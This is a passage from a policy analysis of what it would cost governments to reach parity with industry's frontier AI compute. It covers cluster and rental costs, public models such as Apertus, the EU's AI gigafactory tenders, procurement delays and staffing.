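Apertus has far fewer parameters than A.X K1 but costs twice as much to serve, because all 70 billion are active for every token. A service might need two or three times its average number of chips at busy times of day. Tasks in which the model works by itself for hours would cost far more than answering questions.

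These figures count against parity. A government could give its whole population access to a modest model for less than the price of many public IT systems, but a frontier model would require a second very large cluster, with costs recurring every year. The Public AI Network wants access to be free or at cost. Offering a frontier model for free would be a large public programme, and offering it at cost would mean charging more than many people would pay.

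The Apertus team avoids the problem by publishing the parameters and leaving users to pay for the chips. This suits a canton or a company with its own servers, but it does less for people without them. In his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that an AI system with an open licence can still be out of reach for most people because the computing power, data and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere.

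### Who uses a model that is behind

Apertus has found users, though not many by the standards of a large company. Ibrahim reports that it had been downloaded more than four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use because many come from automated systems and curious developers. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derivative models.

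The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, since it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot send them to just any company. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradicted themselves. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in it that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), likewise argues that comparing Apertus with ChatGPT misses the point, because the project also trains specialists and gives others a base to build on.

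The best argument for models behind the frontier is that many tasks require only a certain level of capability. Once a translation is accurate enough that an official rarely has to correct it, a more capable model adds little, while privacy, price and openness still matter. The level a given task requires stays roughly constant, so public models can do more of these tasks each year as they improve. A model three years behind the frontier can do everything that the best models did well three years ago.

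Critics of lagging models can reply that users' expectations rise too, and that switching to something better is easy. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus extensively, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, and calls that gap enormous for such a fast-moving field. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, and by September 2026 had not used it in any client project. Its main concern was whether the sources supported every part of an answer. People want public models for services like this, so unsupported claims are a more serious failure than a low score in advanced mathematics. However, some of the errors came from the search software around the model, and Liip found version 1.5 better at following instructions and at declining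 to answer when it lacked information.

Low use can also keep a model behind. Companies learn from millions of users which answers are bad, and a public model with few users gets little of this feedback. Partnerships with consumer services are one remedy, and they cost far less than a frontier cluster. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, which makes the AI assistant Lumo, will give the Apertus researchers feedback that its users volunteer. Upstage similarly plans to reach the Korean public through the web portal Daum.

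South Korea's ministry tried to measure usefulness directly in August 2026, when it scored four national models, giving up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' ratings. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reports that the model from the start-up Motif Technologies came first on benchmarks but last with both experts and users. Users gave it 14.1 points, compared with 19.1 for A.X K2. The ministry eliminated Motif, as *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) also reports. Four models are too few to support a general rule about whether benchmark scores predict usefulness.

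LG AI Research, which remains in the competition, draws the opposite lesson about size. Its co-head, Im Woo-hyung, told 안 and 서 that small models alone will not close the gap with the big technology companies and that building a much larger one was unavoidable. He is right if the aim is to compete with those companies for their customers. A public model for Ticino's migration office would instead compete with an open-weight model that the canton could run just as privately on the same servers. The public model would need to be about as good, or to offer something the other lacks, such as training data that is known and lawful. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how high this standard can be, but Solar Open 2 met it on Korean office work with a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier training run.

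Thresholds do not help when a model's value depends on being better than somebody else's. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if an enemy uses advanced AI to attack American infrastructure, the government and industry will almost certainly need even better AI to defend it. A model three years behind might be useless for that, and a government that relied on a company's model would have to accept the company's terms. This is the most persuasive reason for a state to train at the frontier, but it supports a secret defence system better than a public option. Enemies could download the model if the government published its parameters, while keeping it for government agencies would leave the public dependent on the same few companies.

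## What parity would cost and what the money would displace

Matching Colossus 2 as it stood in November 2026 would cost a government about $47 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the 946 megawatts of computing hardware at the site in June cost $35.8 billion, or $37.8 million per megawatt. The $47 billion figure applies that rate to the 1,246 megawatts the site had by late November. NSF's budget is about $9 billion a year, so building the cluster once would take more than five years of the agency's entire budget.

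### The parts of the bill

Most of the money goes on computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion of it for computing equipment and $14 billion for buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A memory shortage can therefore make a cluster more expensive even while processors get cheaper.

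Electricity costs much less than the hardware. Under the assumptions in Epoch AI's cost model (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%), a one-gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes analyst Stacy Rasgon's figure of $1.3 billion, which assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting power quickly can add to the cost. SpaceXAI installed its own gas turbines for Colossus 2, whereas Epoch AI's model assumes a grid connection.

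The largest recurring cost is replacing chips as they age. With the purchase price and interest spread over the life of the equipment, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. For a cluster the size of Colossus 2, the central estimate is $10.6 billion a year. A government can borrow at lower rates than a company, which would reduce this somewhat, but it would still spend roughly NSF's whole budget each year to keep the cluster at the same size.

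A frontier laboratory needs many researchers, even though its data centre needs few people on site. A thousand researchers at an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, would add $0.5 billion a year. A government that rents compute also has to pay for every failed and exploratory run. On a cluster it owns, these runs produce no separate bill but leave less time for the final run.

### Keeping level for four years

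Industry's largest cluster keeps growing, so a single purchase gives parity for only a few months. The hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion in March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading cluster had roughly doubled every year. On that trend, the largest clusters in four successive years would cost $7 billion, $14 billion, $28 billion and $56 billion. A government that replaced its whole cluster each year would pay $105 billion in total. If old chips kept their full value, it would pay only the difference each year, for a total of $56 billion.

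The lower total is a slight underestimate, because newer chips do more for the same money. Cluster performance grew 2.5-fold a year while cost doubled, so last year's cluster supplies only 40% of the performance needed this year. The government would have to buy the other 60% at current prices, which brings the total to $66 billion.

These sums are out of date, since the leading cluster now costs far more than $14 billion. Updating them requires assumptions about chip performance per dollar and the size of the largest site. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI, reports that chip performance per dollar improves by 37% a year. Epoch AI expects the largest single site to reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. Colossus 2 currently costs $32,000 per H100-equivalent. If performance per dollar rises by 37% by November 2027, that site would cost about $82 billion, or 1.7 times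 as much as Colossus 2. The table uses this 1.7-fold growth in cost and, for comparison, the older rate of doubling every year.

| First cluster | Yearly growth in cost | Total if old chips keep their full value | Total if old chips count by performance | Total if the cluster is replaced each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (March 2025, hardware only) | 2-fold | $56 billion | $66 billion | $105 billion |
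| $47 billion (November 2026, whole site) | 1.7-fold | $231 billion | $302 billion | $494 billion |
| $47 billion (November 2026, whole site) | 2-fold | $376 billion | $465 billion | $705 billion |

The last column overstates the cost of a real programme because buildings and power lines outlast chips. About $300 billion over four years, excluding electricity and staff, is the most reasonable of these estimates. It would be much lower if companies stopped building larger clusters, and nobody can be confident of a growth rate four years ahead. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading cluster in June 2030 would contain $200 billion of hardware, similar to the $231 billion that the middle row implies for late 2029.

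Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier training by 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. He proposes that the United States and its allies share the work with companies in one project, starting with a pilot and raising investment according to its results. Sharing would make the project affordable for each country, and a pilot would limit the loss if it went badly. But the plan eventually merges the remaining frontier projects into the joint one, so it would achieve parity largely by absorbing the companies' clusters, and its cost would depend on what the governments paid for them.

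### Prices for the other kinds of parity

Matching the largest training run is much cheaper than matching the largest cluster, because a government can rent the chips and then return them. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about 350 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. Newer chips cost more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX about $10 to $12 an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each of these does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the middle of that range equals $4.40 per H100-hour.

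| Kind of parity | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Building the equal of Colossus 2 in November 2026 | $47 billion |
| Stock | Buying as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025 | $640 billion |
| Training run | Renting chips for one run of Grok 4's size | $1–1.5 billion |
| Training run | Renting the equal of Colossus 2 for a hundred days | $16 billion |
| Capability | Half of Anthropic's compute spending in autumn 2026 | $20 billion a year |

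Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the total stock, which is therefore about 20 million. At Colossus 2's price of $32,000 each, the whole stock would cost about $640 billion. Governments already own a small part of it, but company holdings have grown since.

The cost estimate for capability parity is the roughest. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about half goes to research and training. That half covers failed and exploratory runs as well as final ones, so it is much larger than the cost of training Grok 4. The cost of access parity depends on how many researchers the government wants to equip.

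### What the same money could buy

The opportunity cost of a public cluster is whatever the government would otherwise have done with the money. The table shows another way to spend the $10.6 billion a year needed to own a cluster equal to Colossus 2. The unit prices are round assumptions. The machines are priced above the large-site rate because small sites cost more per chip.

| Alternative | Quantity | Cost per year |
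|---|---|---|
| Research grants of $300,000 a year | 12,000 | $3.6 billion |
| Research engineers and data specialists at $250,000 each | 12,000 | $3.0 billion |
| Public datasets: collection, licensing and upkeep | – | $2.0 billion |
| Clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents at $100 million a year each | 20 | $2.0 billion |

The twenty machines alone would have about forty times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot, and each could supply more compute in a month than it took to train Apertus. The engineers would address the shortage that researchers ranked above compute in the survey by Gelles and colleagues. The same sum could instead pay for about 24 programmes of the size the NAIRR task force recommended.

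Supporters of parity can object that a government's science budget is not fixed, so it could pay for the cluster out of defence spending or new borrowing without taking a grant from any biologist. The sum is also small beside what companies already invest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, which is over $400 billion a year. A large country could afford one frontier cluster. But a government with an extra $10.6 billion for AI still has to choose between the cluster and the basket, and the basket looks better for academic science, oversight and most public-interest models.

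The usual reply is that compute has spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for it. Other researchers can build on a published result, engineers take their skills elsewhere, and anyone can use an open-weight model. To favour the cluster, these benefits would have to be larger per dollar than the spillovers from grants, training and data. There is some reason to doubt that they are, since any number of projects can use the same dataset but only one can use a given hour on a chip. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data alone also reduced the compute needed by a factor of twelve. A frontier training run whose data, code and intermediate versions were all public might still have very large spillovers, since no company offers anything like it, but nobody has measured them.

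### What a lag saves

A government that accepts being behind industry can buy a smaller cluster, the size of industry's largest a year or two earlier, and can train a model of a given capability for less money than the company that got there first.

Lagging industry by one year would save about $35 billion of the $47 billion, and lagging by two years would save about $44 billion. According to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta led in mid-October 2025 with about 370,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus led in November 2024 with about 100,000. At $32,000 per H100-equivalent, matching Fairwater would cost $12 billion and matching Colossus would cost $3.2 billion.

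The second saving comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 37% a year. The 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured from data and algorithms together between 2019 and 2025 works out to 1.9-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Combined with the improvement in chips, these estimates imply that a fixed capability becomes 2.6 to 3.9 times cheaper each year. Matching the result of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $260–390 million in one year and $70–150 million in two.

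OpenAI's recent pretraining results suggest that progress may now be faster than this, but a public laboratory gets the full saving only if it learns the better methods. Chips also don't get cheaper every year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so anyone who waited those five months would have paid almost 40% more.

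The next table combines the savings. The four-year totals use the assumptions in the middle row of the earlier table and count old chips by performance. The last column gives the cost of renting compute, at late-2026 prices, to train a model as capable as one the leading cluster of that date could have produced in a hundred days. It uses the slower estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Lag | Cluster needed now (H100-equivalents) | Cost to build | Cost of holding the lag for four years | Rent for one training run |
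|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,475,000 | $47 billion | $302 billion | $16 billion |
| One year | 370,000 | $12 billion | $127 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Two years | 100,000 | $3.2 billion | $53 billion | $0.3 billion |

Staying within two years of industry would cost a government much more than getting there. A government that started with $3.2 billion would have to spend more each year to keep up, and its total over four years would exceed NSF's entire budget for the period. Some public programmes are already buying on roughly this scale. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists two systems for the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 Blackwell chips between them. Colossus 2 had that many in October 2025, when Epoch AI put its cost at $9.1 billion.

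### Renting chips and letting them out

For one training run, renting is much cheaper than buying. The first phase of Colossus 2 cost about $83,000 per chip, including its share of the buildings, while renting a chip for a hundred days at $11 an hour costs $26,400. After about ten months the rent would exceed the purchase price, so a laboratory that expects to work continuously for years should buy if it can wait for construction and bear the risk of its chips going out of date.

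A government that owned a cluster could also rent part of it to companies, as SpaceX does. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and Parekh describes monthly rents in the billions of dollars. Owning a Blackwell chip costs about $2.10 an hour under Epoch AI's model. If the government could rent out each chip for $11 an hour, renting out a fifth of the cluster would pay for all of it.

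This answers the complaint about cost better than it first seems to, but it assumes that rents stay at scarcity levels for the life of the chips. If rents fell by 40% a year as newer chips arrived, the average rent over five years would be about $5, and the government would have to rent out two-fifths of the chips. It would also risk being left with chips it couldn't rent out. SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips.

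The more rent the cluster could earn, the more the government's own use of it costs. If a company would pay $11 for an hour on a chip, each hour that a public project uses costs the government $11 in lost rent. A hundred-day run on the whole cluster would forgo $16 billion, the same amount it would cost to rent the chips from somebody else. The government might profit from renting out the cluster, but it could spend that profit on any of the alternatives, including grants.

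### The fall in AI shares

AI and chip shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite closed 18% below its October record, and Nvidia had lost about $2.7 trillion in market value. But Petrov (2026) found in *AI Stock Crash* that GPU and memory prices had kept rising through November. Share prices reflect expected profits, while chip prices depend on current demand, so the fall in shares is not by itself a reason to expect cheaper computing capacity or to wait for it.

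Rents have since begun to fall. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributes this to new supply rather than weaker demand, including about 300 megawatts of capacity that lost its foreign tenants under new US export rules.

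The fall in rental prices may not have reached the capacity that parity requires. In a post on X reported by 凤凰网, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in response to the figures that rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising steeply, and that prices had dropped mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections. Musk has computing capacity to rent out, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the fall in autumn 2026 made medium-sized public machines cheaper to rent but did not reduce the cost of a public frontier cluster.

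Even a large discount would not change the case for parity much. If computing hardware became 25% cheaper, a cluster matching Colossus 2 would cost about $39 billion instead of $47 billion. The leading cluster's cost is growing 1.7-fold a year, which would cancel that saving in about four months.

A prolonged slump could matter more by slowing the companies themselves. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on investors and lenders. If that funding stopped, the leading cluster might stop growing, and a government could catch up with one large purchase, possibly of an unfinished site from a company in trouble. It would be buying when investors had concluded that so much compute was not worth its price. That might be sensible if the government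 wanted the compute for purposes that investors ignore, but the slump would also leave it few tenants.

### Whether public buying would raise other people's prices

When chips are scarce, a new buyer mostly gets them by outbidding other buyers, so the total number in use barely grows. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 providers had no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU, and that customers who had capacity would not give it up even after prices rose. AI demand had also raised prices for memory, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines. A large public order at that time would have raised costs for universities and start-ups, which are some of the groups public compute is supposed to help.

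How much the order would raise chip prices depends on its size relative to the market. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 590,000 Blackwell chips. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026, so the order would be about 2.5% of 2027's supply. Its share of the computing power would be larger, since many of the other chips are weaker. If supply were fixed and other buyers cut their purchases by 1% for each 1% rise in price, prices would rise by about 2.5%. If they cut back by only a quarter as much, which seems plausible for companies competing with one another, prices would rise by about 10%. Several governments pursuing parity at once would multiply the increase. Over a few years, reliable orders would encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which would ease the pressure on prices.

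Power may stay scarce for longer. Air Street Press argues that the constraint on new clusters has moved from chips to power, land, cooling and permits. If a region can supply only one more gigawatt, a public cluster that uses it leaves none for a company. The public sector would then move closer to parity, partly by slowing industry down, and local electricity customers would face the same demand whether the cluster was public or private. A government could avoid most of these effects by buying when suppliers have unsold stock, as some did in late November 2026, and by choosing 10,000-chip machines, which need only about 20 megawatts each.

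## Whether governments can build and run frontier clusters

The cost estimates so far assume that a government gets the cluster it pays for, on time. Many opponents of parity doubt this, arguing that public procurement is too slow to keep up with a target that more than doubles every year, that governments cannot attract or keep the people who run such machines, and that the budget may be cut once the ministers who approved it leave office.

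### What delay does to a cluster

Suppose a government orders a cluster exactly as large as industry's biggest, and the contract fixes the number and type of chips. While the builders work, the leading cluster keeps growing by a factor of g each year. If the public cluster opens t years after the order, then

size relative to the leader at opening = 1 / g<sup>t</sup>

If the largest cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, a public cluster that matches its size when ordered but takes 3.3 years to open will then be about a twentieth of the leader's size. The European Union's AI gigafactories have a timetable of that length. The Commission announced them in February 2025, and they should open in mid-2028, as Bertuzzi reports in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*.

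| Wait | Example | Relative size if the leader grows 2.5-fold a year | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | xAI's construction of the first half of Colossus | 74% | 67% |
| 18 months | The longest set-up time the EU allows for a gigafactory | 25% | 17% |
| 2 years | The EU's announcement to its choice of builders | 16% | 9% |
| 3.3 years | The EU's announcement to the planned opening | 5% | 2% |

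*The AI Gigafactory*, an article critical of the EU's gigafactory plan, contrasts the plan with Colossus, the cluster xAI built in 122 days. It also reports a worry that much of the budget will go on chips that lose value before the sites open. xAI saved time partly by moving into a disused factory and running gas turbines whose permits local groups disputed, and a government would find the turbines hard to defend.

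Delay does less damage if the contract fixes a budget instead of a chip. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 37% a year, so a government that waited until the end of the 3.3 years to choose its chips would get 2.8 times as much performance for the same money. Its cluster would still be about a seventh the size of the leading cluster when it opened. To match the leading cluster at opening, the government would have had to budget seven times what the leading cluster at the time of the order cost.

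### The EU's gigafactories

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen first proposed four or five sites with 100,000 AI chips each. Each would have been half the size of Colossus, then the largest known cluster. Companies were interested, with 76 bids for 60 sites in 16 countries during an informal round in 2025, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*.

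In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gave the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking an adequate legal basis for supporting such sites, which it had lacked. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. The private consortium that builds the site covers the remaining investment and all the running costs. Public authorities receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, and the EU's share is free for public bodies and for innovation by small companies. The EU may also award free time by competition to projects that build open frontier models.

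EuroHPC JU had planned to invite bids in "February 2026 or later", and did so on 30 July. It chose to provide support by promising to buy computing time. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the programme into medium and large sites.

| | Medium sites (four) | Large sites (three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
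| EU money per site for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for expansion, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The widely reported minimums of 25,000 chips for a medium site and 40,000 for a large one are correct, but they apply only to the opening phase. They are also measured in H100-equivalents, so about 16,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would meet the 40,000 minimum. If von der Leyen meant 100,000 of whatever chips were newest, the target of 100,000 H100-equivalents for a large site is less than half the computing power she proposed. A medium site could qualify by opening with only 4% more computing power than JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany that EuroHPC JU puts at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but doing so doesn't raise the ceilings on EU funding.

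Only €1 billion of the EU's contribution is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. Matching national money raises the firm public commitment to at least €2 billion, out of the roughly €30 billion the Commission hopes the programme will bring in.

The subsidy also cannot exceed 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment, so a large site must spend about €1.2 billion on equipment to receive the full €200 million for its opening phase. EuroHPC JU expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. Even if a €5 billion site spent everything on equipment, it could receive only €850 million, less than the €1 billion ceiling for the two phases together.

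None of this comes close to parity. Industry's largest single site will have about 6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028 if it grows 2.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's forecast for November 2027. A large gigafactory that opens with the minimum of 40,000 chips would have less than 1% of that. Industry's leading cluster passed 40,000 H100-equivalents in the second half of 2024, so the gigafactory would be almost four years behind. If it did nothing else, it could repeat the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model, in about a year, or in about five months once fully expanded.

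The programme looks better as a way of widening access. The seven sites together would open with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents. Public authorities can pay for at most about a third of the equipment's cost, and the price of each hour must also cover buildings, electricity, services and profit. At minimum scale, the authorities would therefore probably get fewer than 75,000 H100-equivalents' worth of time. That could still be many times the NAIRR pilot's capacity, and it is within the range that academic science could justify. But the time would be spread over seven sites, and if public authorities want a large block of chips for one training run, operators only have to provide it on a "best-efforts" basis.

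### A timetable that keeps moving

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that countries could finish their budget procedures. Anyone who had already submitted a bid had to resubmit it.

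The deadline for large sites then moved to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) allows 18 months from selection to the start of operations. If the contracts are signed at the end of March 2027, a site that takes the full 18 months will open at the end of September 2028, after the planned date. Expansion could take up to another year once the money is available.

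The funding arrangements explain some of the delay. Several countries hoped to pay their share from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In March 2026 an industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), complained that they would have to sign contracts for this money by June and pay it out by August, which it thought impossible for projects this complex. The Council's regulation let countries meet the deadline by irrevocably transferring the money to EuroHPC JU by 31 August, but countries that did this had to commit it months before anyone knew which sites would win.

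### Whose demand the public money supports

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects to the scheme's purpose as well as its execution. Public authorities would guarantee part of the revenue of private sites, whose other main customers might be the American technology companies that the EU wants to depend on less. The tender terms allow large cloud companies to become "anchor customers", control the services they run on their part of a site, and escape many of the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest. Open Future points out that European data centre builders already often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because their contracts repay the investment sooner.

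As safeguards, operators must screen end users across the whole site, including those of anchor customers, and bidders must have a plan with deadlines for attracting more European customers. How well these safeguards work will depend on the contracts. If an American cloud company took the other two-thirds of a site, European researchers would still get their hours, but the site would do little for European independence.

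Open Future also argues that building on this scale ahead of demand steers European AI towards the kinds of work that need very large machines. This argument is stronger for a cluster that matches industry's largest, because a government that had spent tens of billions on one would be under pressure to find work that justified it.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks the gigafactories seem more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded resource. A site that gets a third of its equipment money from the state is a mixed cluster under the definitions used earlier. The EU has chosen not to build a frontier cluster itself, so the programme is poor evidence about whether governments can. It is better evidence of how long governments take to agree on what to buy, who will pay and who will build it.

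### Public machines that worked

Governments have delivered very large computers, and some have done so quickly. The table compares four of these computers with the largest known AI system at the time the government ordered or announced each one and at the time it began running.

| Machine | Ordered or announced | Running | H100-equivalents | Relative to the leader at first | Relative to the leader when running |
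|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, US | May 2019 | May 2022 | 14,600 | 4 times | The largest |
| El Capitan, US | August 2019 | November 2024 | 44,000 | 13 times | 44% |
| Isambard-AI, UK | September 2023 | July 2025 | 5,400 | 37% | 2% |
| JUPITER, Germany | October 2023 | September 2025 | 24,000 | 1.6 times | 8% |

The two American machines took the longest but stayed closest to the leader. The US Department of Energy compensated for its slow procurement by ordering machines far larger than any that existed, with processors still in development. For El Capitan, it signed the contract in 2019, chose the processors in 2020, and raised the performance target by about a third. This worked while other owners' machines grew slowly. Frontier was the largest known system when it started running, although most scientists had to wait until 2023 to use it. By the time El Capitan was ready, xAI had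 built a cluster more than twice as large.

Companies do much of the work of building and running the US government's supercomputers. The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses Frontier, but pays a contractor, UT-Battelle, to run the laboratory. The contractor's employees are not civil servants, so the laboratory has more freedom over pay and hiring than a government department. Hardware companies such as IBM and HPE design and install the computers. The department's Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, also relies on company partners.

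Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the best evidence that a public body can build a cluster quickly. The UK government announced it in September 2023, the first 168 chips were working by the following spring, and all 5,448 were running 22 months after the announcement. It cost about £225 million. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, took 23 months from contract to inauguration. Both projects saved time by using prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building.

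Isambard-AI had no serious delay, but it fell from more than a third of the leading cluster's size to about 2% in 22 months because the leading cluster grew about twentyfold, much faster than the long-run trend. Isambard-AI also uses only about 5 megawatts, which is easy to find on an existing site. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 needs about 250 times as much power, and no government has shown that it can secure that much for a single research machine in under two years.

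### Whether experts would come and stay

Lockwood, who worked at a Department of Energy supercomputing centre before joining Microsoft, thinks staffing is the largest obstacle. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal for public data centres and models. They expected mission-driven public employees to cost less, but Lockwood replies that no such employees exist in AI. He thinks governments will keep losing experts to industry until they offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports the highest performers.

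Lockwood criticizes Sitaraman and Pascal for treating government and industry as opposites and ignoring decades of successful partnership, in which the Department of Energy and NSF paid contractors to provide national supercomputers. In his notes on government and AI, he sees a continuing role for the state in traditional scientific computing, AI for science, and work on safety and trustworthiness. But he believes the state will never catch up with industry, because paying customers are more demanding than researchers. Scientists can wait if the Frontier supercomputer is six or twelve months late, but AI companies can win or lose fortunes in that time.

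Lockwood has a stake in this argument because he made it while working in the AI infrastructure business, and Microsoft sells computing services that a public cluster might replace. He says he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist, and he draws on experience rather than data about how many people leave or why. But he has worked in both the public and private sectors, and his claim fits the earlier evidence on industry salaries and on researchers' preference for more staff over more compute.

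The national laboratories show that public institutions and their contractors can operate a large machine. Training a frontier model on it also takes people who know which data, methods and settings work at that scale, and nearly all of them work for the leading companies. No public team has yet shown that it can complete a frontier-scale training run. The Swiss team behind Apertus completed a large run, but with only about 1% of Grok 4's compute.

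Higher pay would not cost much compared with the machine. Doubling the $500,000 assumed earlier for each of a thousand researchers would add about 5% to the yearly cost of a cluster equal to Colossus 2. Governments find it difficult to pay more mainly because voters and other public employees object to very high salaries. A contractor-run laboratory can avoid some of that objection. Lockwood also suggests sabbaticals and joint appointments with industry, and staffing plans that assume people will leave after a few years, as postdoctoral researchers do. Constant turnover is tolerable on a machine with many separate users but riskier for a team that trains one very large model, because much of what the team learns is never written down.

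### Budgets that change with governments

In October 2023 the UK's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an £800 million supercomputer. Labour won the election the following July and cancelled the project in August, saying the Conservatives had promised it without setting aside the money. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it. Labour revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. If the leading cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, a ten-month pause like this one more than halves a public cluster's size relative to it.

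California has not funded the public cluster it plans to build. SB 53, a 2025 state law, provides for a group of experts to design CalCompute, a public cloud for research and for AI that benefits the public, but that provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill that included CalCompute because of the bill's rules for AI companies. The NAIRR, which has no statute of its own, is also exposed to political decisions like these. In his notes, Lockwood cites swings of 8% in public research budgets and argues that such uncertainty drives away staff and industrial partners.

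The gigafactories depend on many governments. A Spanish consortium bidding for a large site includes the national government, the government of Catalonia, Telefónica and Banco Santander. El Derecho reports that the conservative People's Party has won Spain's general election, so different ministers may soon be responsible for the national share.

Private investors change their minds too. Techzine reports that OpenAI has backed out of Stargate UK, a private data-centre project, and the autumn drop in AI shares could lead other companies to build less. But when one company retreats, another may take the lead, as several have since 2024. A country with a single public cluster has no replacement if its government loses interest.

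### Building machines that nobody uses

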